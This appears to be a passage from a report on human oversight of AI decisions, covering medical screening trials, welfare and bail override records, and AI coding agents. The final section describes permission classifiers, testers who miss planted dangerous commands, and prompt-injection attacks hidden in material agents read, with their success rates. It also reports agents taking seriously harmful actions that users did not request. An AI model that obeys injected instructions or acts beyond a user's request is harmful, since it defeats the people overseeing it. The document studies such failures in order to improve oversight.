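In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, questioned a language model about it for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

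Participants were 55% accurate before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. They rejected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the right ones, so they were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To match a model that is 75% accurate, they needed to be three times as likely. They did worse than copying despite spending about seven minutes on each question. The count of 72 also overstates how well they caught errors themselves, because in 20 of those cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

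People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved by talking to the model. Their stated confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right than the others' was. A bonus for good questioning made no difference.

In the second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and could check them online. One group also got a plan from GPT-4 for researching the claims. The plan didn't help overall, and after their research both groups were more confident in the answers, even when they were wrong. An employer might therefore take an hour of research as a sign of careful review when it had mainly made the reviewer more confident.

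Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the success probably came from participants answering on their own when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

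### Deferral

In the experiments so far, reviewers looked at every case. Deferral uses their time more selectively. The system scores each case by how likely its answer is to be wrong, or how much harm an error would do, and passes cases that score above a threshold to a person. It decides the rest itself. The organisation often sets the threshold according to how many cases its staff can review properly. It also needs to audit a sample of the cases that no one reviewed, because otherwise it would not learn whether the system decided them correctly.

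Using the AI's confidence score to choose which cases people review works only if the score separates errors from right answers. In the experiments on beer and book reviews, the half of the cases on which the AI was less confident contained seven of its eight errors. A person who reviewed only that half would have had twice as long for each case, but would have missed the eighth error, where the AI was confidently wrong.

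The largest test of this idea is MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme. It uses a cautious form of deferral, since the AI never clears a mammogram by itself. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI decides which women still need the second one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

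1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists see the score but look at the images first without any marks from the AI. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI then marks suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.
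5. If a case is difficult, two radiologists can discuss it in a meeting and decide together.

In earlier studies of the same AI, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in examinations it scored 10. A second reader therefore has far fewer cancers to find in the other nine tenths of examinations.

The radiologists formally decided which women to recall, but the trial's rules gave the AI some of the real authority. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so they needed a strong reason to disagree with the AI. This rule may counteract the "AI neglect" that Moehring and colleagues found among radiologists.

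### What MASAI found

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so the same radiologists read for both groups. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

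| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened than radiologists without it, with 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms.

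Interval cancers are those found after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years. They are the best measure of what screening missed. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to at most 20% more of them. The result was within that limit, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced these later diagnoses by 12%. The confidence interval does not support such a firm statement, because it includes a sizeable reduction, no change and a moderate increase. The difference was 82 cases against 93. There were also fewer large and fewer aggressive interval cancers in the AI group, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as a description.

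Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was also significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). But by the end of the two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the 65 extra cancers would probably have been found later without AI. Others may never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity but harms the women, who go through unnecessary treatment. The next rounds of screening should help show how many there were of each kind. The trial has not yet shown whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

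It also tested one AI system on one type of machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. Screening programmes elsewhere have had similar results, though without random assignment. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while reading work fell by a third.

A benefits office could copy the procedure by having two caseworkers read the riskiest tenth of refusals and one read the rest. Measuring how many errors the caseworkers missed would be harder. Sweden's cancer registry eventually records most of the tumours that radiologists missed, but a family that wrongly loses its housing support may disappear from the office's records.

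### Letting the AI check the person

Another remedy is to have the person decide first and the AI check for mistakes. The person can't become complacent about a recommendation she hasn't seen, and she keeps practising the work. She also doesn't have to watch for rare errors, because she needs to stop only when the AI raises an alert.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built such a tool with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers rather than doctors. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, reads their notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians can ignore a yellow light but must open and acknowledge a red one before they continue, though they can still reject its advice. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne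 Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda, which both have an interest in the result.

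How Penda introduced the tool mattered a great deal. Clinicians had to request feedback from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. With the new version, treatment errors fell by just 4% in the first weeks, when alerts were unreliable and clinicians often left them unresolved. During those weeks, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The larger reduction in errors came after Penda fixed the alerts and began promoting the tool.

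The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out, which is the opposite of deskilling. But physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green light for treatment, so a clinician who relied on the green light would have missed many problems. That percentage is uncertain because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

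The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The difference was largest when the tool responded many times.

### Better notes without clearly better health

A randomised trial in the same network then tested whether patients benefited. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers in 2025 and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that a diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high.

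Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and the others saw 401. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, though it is still compatible with no effect. News reports of a 23% decrease refer to this figure.

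Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool can prevent few failures. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Rarity may be only part of the explanation. The panel judged clinicians' notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. Patients' own reports can also be a poor measure of care. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they were pleased to leave with a prescription.

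Clinicians in the trial kept the final say, but in the panel's view they often used it badly. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28% of cases.

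The tool cost four cents per patient, and clinicians who had it spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the first study may be avoidable. This arrangement would still save little labour, because a person does all of the original work. It also can't be used to supervise an AI agent that has already acted.

### Planted test cases

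An employer can also leave the AI and the screen as they are and change the reviewer's job. Scanners at many airports insert images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags, then immediately tell the screener that the image was a test and whether she caught it. These tests make targets less rare, which should help screeners stay vigilant. They also give screeners feedback they seldom get from real bags, since nobody tells them about a knife they missed.

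Planted cases are useful for AI oversight mainly because they measure *d*. Suppose ten caseworkers each review 80 claims a day and the system is wrong on 1% of them, so each caseworker sees fewer than one real error a day. If the office adds two claims with wrong recommendations to each caseworker's day, she will see more than three times as many errors, and the extra claims will take her 12 minutes. In a week, the office will have 100 test results. If the caseworkers catch 70 of the planted errors, their true detection rate for such cases is probably between 60% and 78%. The office would also need to plant claims with right recommendations to estimate *f*, or it might reward people for rejecting everything.

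The estimate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Caseworkers might learn to spot a planted mistake in the income figures and still miss a form of discrimination that nobody had considered. The office must also make sure that no planted refusal ever reaches a claimant. Airports have shown that an organisation can run such tests every day, but a benefits office can't infer from this how many more real errors its caseworkers would catch.

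### Second reviewers and rotation

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed if they miss different things. If each independently misses 40% of errors, together they miss 16%, but if both overlook the same errors, they still miss 40%. In breast screening, a combined analysis of studies cited by Lång and colleagues found that a second reader detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 additional readings. Countries short of radiologists struggle to find enough readers for this, so MASAI reserved most second readings for the riskiest tenth.

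In MASAI, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden. This probably made the two readings less independent. The EU's two-person rule avoids some of this problem by requiring separate confirmations, though both people may still see the same persuasive match on their screens.

Rotation moves people to other work before their attention fades, and it mainly helps a human on the loop. The decline Mackworth measured gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a change of task might restore. Rotation wouldn't help a reviewer who is alert but trusts the system too much. It also requires several trained people and a careful handover between them.

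### Making oversight a better job

Reviewers may also stop trying because the work is dull or seems pointless. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. They also wanted a clearly defined role and a way to talk to other reviewers.

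Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. Each week, as part of their normal job, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on the assistant's answers. They found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students and one another, and could not see what difference their feedback made.

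The researchers then added two features to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature created a sense of community. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had some reason to, because the lecturer used it to update the assistant only once during the study, and a better interface cannot make an organisation act on reviewers' feedback.

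Neither study measured whether happier reviewers catch more errors. It seems plausible that they do, but a filter might also lead people to choose interesting conversations over risky ones. The field study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can suggest such effects but not test them.

### Which remedies have improved real outcomes

| Remedy | Most realistic test | Effect on decisions | Effect on the people concerned |
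|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Online experiments | No gain over a confidence score | Unknown |
| Cognitive forcing | Experiment with 48 physicians and trainees | No gain in accuracy | Unknown |
| Arguments for both answers | Online experiment | Better when the AI was wrong, no clear overall gain | Unknown |
| AI sets the number of readers | Randomised trial in breast screening | 29% more cancers found with 44% fewer readings | Interval cancers no more than 20% higher; effect on deaths unknown |
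| AI checks the clinician | Randomised trial in primary care | Better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant difference in treatment failures |
| Better interface and work design | Field study of eight tutors | Some tasks more engaging; detection not measured | Unknown |

The MASAI trial comes closest to showing a benefit outside the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?* also finds the strongest evidence for medical AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the system points to something in an image that a doctor can examine. This success may not carry over to a caseworker deciding whether a claimant lives alone, because she has no such image to check.

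The field trials also make a different comparison from the laboratory experiments. MASAI and the Penda trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, so they show what AI adds to human work. Human oversight is supposed to add something to the AI's work. The question-answering experiment tested directly whether it does, and people made the model's answers worse.

The closest evidence from real screening comes from another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Because these intervals overlap, the radiologist may have added nothing or a few per cent to the number of cancers the AI found.

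## What records of deployed systems show

Few organisations run trials on the scale of MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening study. Most have only the logs of their own systems, and the override rate is the easiest figure to get from them. Logs come from real work with real stakes, which most experiments lack, but they seldom record which recommendations were wrong.

### What an override rate leaves out

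In the symbols of the break-even condition, the override rate is

(1 − *p*) × *d* + *p* × *f*

where *p* is the system's accuracy, and *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right recommendations that reviewers reject. Very different offices can produce the same rate.

| Reviewers | *p* | *d* | *f* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error and nothing else | 95% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
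| Reject every twentieth claim without reading it | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Miss most of the errors of a poor system | 80% | 25% | 0% | 5% |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous as a low one. Caseworkers who overrule 30% of recommendations may be catching a bad system's errors, or they may be overruling sound recommendations to approve claimants with foreign names.

To tell these cases apart, an office needs the right answer for a sample of claims, including some on which the caseworker agreed with the system, because any errors she missed will be in those. It should also know which groups of claimants the overrides affect, and how much time and paperwork an override takes. The right answer is usually the hardest to get, because a decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was correct. For example, a court that keeps a defendant in jail until his trial never learns whether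 he would have turned up if released.

### Job centres in Poland

The software that sorted Polish job seekers into three profiles put about a third of them in one that excluded them from most programmes. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so they evidently knew they could.

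Despite the low rate, many job centres were dissatisfied with the system. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. But a counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could check, and the screen displayed a warning that the system registered every change. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

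The counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. By 2015, more than two thirds of interviews took four minutes or less.

Even so, counsellors influenced the results more than 0.58% suggests. The software took eight of its 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor entered the rest by matching what the person said to options the person could not see. The options for what made it hard to find work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she entered "too much competition" if the person's main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-search and self-presentation skills if the person was dirty. Choosing an answer doesn't count as an override, so the log showed her agreeing with a result she had partly produced.

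Nobody can tell from these records how many wrong profiles the counsellors let through, because there is no independent measure of a person's "employment potential". They do show that counsellors had a formal right to overrule the software and that exercising that right was burdensome. The government decided to abolish the system after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the system used.

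### A child-welfare hotline with a faulty score

A technical fault in Pennsylvania allowed researchers to identify which recommendations were wrong, which they could not do with the Polish records. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

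Because of the fault, the model received some wrong inputs, often zeros where the county's databases held real entries. Most displayed scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

Staff used the score but did not follow it blindly. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, these two rates would have been similar. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label about as often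 as families who had it, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff had more difficulty with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They therefore overruled 43% of the mistaken labels, which is not much more than the share of correct labels they overruled (at most 34%). De-Arteaga and colleagues find it surprising that staff overruled labels so often when doing so required a supervisor's approval.

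Later outcomes suggest that staff had good reasons to distrust the low scores. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Families whom nobody investigated can't be checked this way.

The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because it is what the model would have produced with better data rather than the true risk to the child. Some of the differences arose because information about the adults changed as a case developed. If an investigation itself led to new entries, it could have raised the family's recalculated score and made the staff's judgement look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected scores less than the fault did.

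### Why the two offices behaved differently

Both systems made overriding harder than agreeing, so the extra step alone can't explain why overrides were rare in Poland and common in Pennsylvania. The hotline staff had better information. They heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which still showed the correct entries when the model received zeros. A Polish counsellor had entered most of the answers herself after a few minutes of conversation, so she had little other information that could contradict the result.

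The two agencies also expected different things of their staff. In Allegheny County, the score was one factor among several, meant mainly for calls where the caller's information was vague or incomplete. The Polish ministry had introduced profiling partly to reduce its staff's discretion, and its training materials mentioned overrides for cases where a person's attitude didn't match their answers. That encouraged counsellors to look for dishonest claimants more than for software errors.

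The hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, and suggest that new staff may need training in using the other sources. They also note that the score came with no explanation. An explanation might have revealed the fault, or persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

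These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them, and the two systems differed in many other ways. An organisation could test them by varying one thing at a time, for example by dropping the written justification in half of its offices.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

The hotline staff were correcting faulty inputs, and it is harder to improve on a score whose inputs are right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

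A judge who overrules the algorithm may be more lenient than its designers rather than mistaken about risk. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm's ranking would have produced at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge chose less well than the algorithm. Leniency can't explain the difference, because both release 80 people.

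The judge detained some of those 80 defendants, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so judges see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers compared failure rates across stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if every defendant below a given score went free. Without this comparison, the court's data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

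In one study of pretrial release decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

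The skilled and unskilled judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The unskilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

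The judges' working conditions may explain part of their poor results. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. The hotline staff in Pennsylvania, by contrast, could listen to a caller and search the records. But the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm read the same kind of report, so the procedure can't be the whole explanation.

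The method also depends on how well the researchers extrapolated to defendants who were not released. They got similar results using several extrapolation methods and different definitions of failure.

### When a judge has other aims

The comparison works for bail because the law in that city lets judges consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. In sentencing, a judge may also consider how much punishment a person deserves. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail based on their score received one.

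The score still influenced judges' decisions. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off for the recommendation with those just above it, who were almost identical in other respects. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, the researchers found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending.

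Part of the reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so being young raises a defendant's score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the score was introduced, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points more for young defendants than for older ones. In simulations where judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points more.

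Many of these overrides were mistakes if an override is good only when it reduces crime, but they were a proper use of judicial discretion if a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. Reoffending records can't settle which standard to use. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 version of the study reports that if judges had strictly followed the tool, fewer people would have been incarcerated, but young people would have received longer sentences.

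The same discretion also had less defensible results. In the courts where judges responded most to the score, racial disparities grew after it was introduced, partly because black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. An average override rate would not show either the mercy or the unequal treatment.

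Judges also respond to the risk of blame. In interviews, several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have. A low risk score can protect judges, because they can point to it if the person reoffends. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* describes a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, which fits the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame.

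Elections changed override rates too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges who faced a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon after. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed. An override rate can therefore fall because disagreeing has become riskier for judges, even if neither the system nor the judges' skill has changed.

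### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The ratings helped predict how long people would stay. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

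NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* compared managers rather than individual exceptions to the test, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. They should have ended up with better workers if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, workers stayed about 5% less time, or roughly five days less, based on the median of 99 days among workers who left.

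Some of these exceptions may not have been overrides. The data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. A manager might also have had an unusually weak group of green applicants. The researchers tried to limit both problems by comparing similar applicant pools, but they could not rule them out completely. They also checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but produce more, and found no sign of this among the quarter of workers whose hourly output they could measure.

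The result suggests that these companies would gain from fewer exceptions. It doesn't show that they should forbid exceptions altogether, since a manager who makes mostly bad ones may still make some good ones. The bail study compared each judge with the algorithm, which made it possible to identify the judges worth trusting with discretion. An employer with enough cases per manager could try the same comparison.

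### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

Override records also reveal little about whether reviewers are losing the skill they need, as Bainbridge feared operators would if they only monitored a machine. The best-known field evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compares examinations that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

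Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. In a response to the paper, the computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the centres had become much busier. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas.

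Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After thousands of examinations, they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp in three months. They may instead have come to rely on the AI to point out polyps and searched less carefully when it was off, as readers in one of the mammography experiments did when the AI missed a cancer. A hospital might reverse that habit fairly quickly, whereas lost skill would require retraining. To tell which happened, researchers would need to follow doctors for longer and compare them with colleagues who never used the AI.

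### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents produce far more override data. The coding agent Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before actions such as running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is as ambiguous as the Polish one, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

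Anthropic also measured how often people reject dangerous commands. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while a classifier that Anthropic had built to review such commands blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands shown early in a session to about 5% for those shown after 50 or more requests.

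Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, human testers rejected only six. Adding human review after the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might pay more attention if the classifier handled the routine requests, but the study didn't test this.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may do better when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing permission requests with the classifier. The comparison covers only dangerous commands. Without knowing how many safe commands the testers and the classifier each blocked, nobody can tell which made better decisions overall. At the software company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one command in about 10% of sessions, but it isn't clear how many of those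 blocks were justified.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

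Many users of AI agents no longer approve each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. In August, Anthropic began using a classifier by default to screen the agent's actions in new sessions on most of its subscription plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. These users now monitor the agent instead of approving each action, though Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

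OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and in 19.03% without it. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's classifier. The test measured resistance to attacks, not the quality of human review.

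### What interruptions reveal

People on the loop can still interrupt the agent. New users did so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. Anthropic interprets this difference as a shift in strategy from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the interruption rate has the same weakness as the override rate. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more, or because they let the agent attempt more and it goes wrong more often. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The figures also can't show how many errors users didn't interrupt.

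Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This resembles deferral, but it protects users only if the agent detects when it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Who decides, and how much there is to check

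Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write.

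This division of labour would leave people with considerable control, provided their planning decisions are really their own, which a transcript can't fully establish. In Anthropic's experiment with the farming cooperative, most analysts took the agent's side on choices that were theirs to make, and later gave its arguments as their own reasons. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than an individual command, because it concerns what the user wants and arrives once instead of every few seconds. But some of these rejections were probably requests for a small change, and a good plan can still lead to bad code.

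Checking the execution is much harder because there is so much of it. Each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, and code usually takes longer to understand than prose. Yet the median turn in Anthropic's earlier study lasted about 45 seconds. Experts, who are best able to check the work, received about 3,200 words per instruction, while novices received about 600.

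People also have more finished work to review. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of the classifier mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. If a team doesn't spend more time on reviews, it has about a fifth less time for each pull request. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and give engineers finished pull requests in the morning, so the engineers can easily miss the choices the agents made.

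Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

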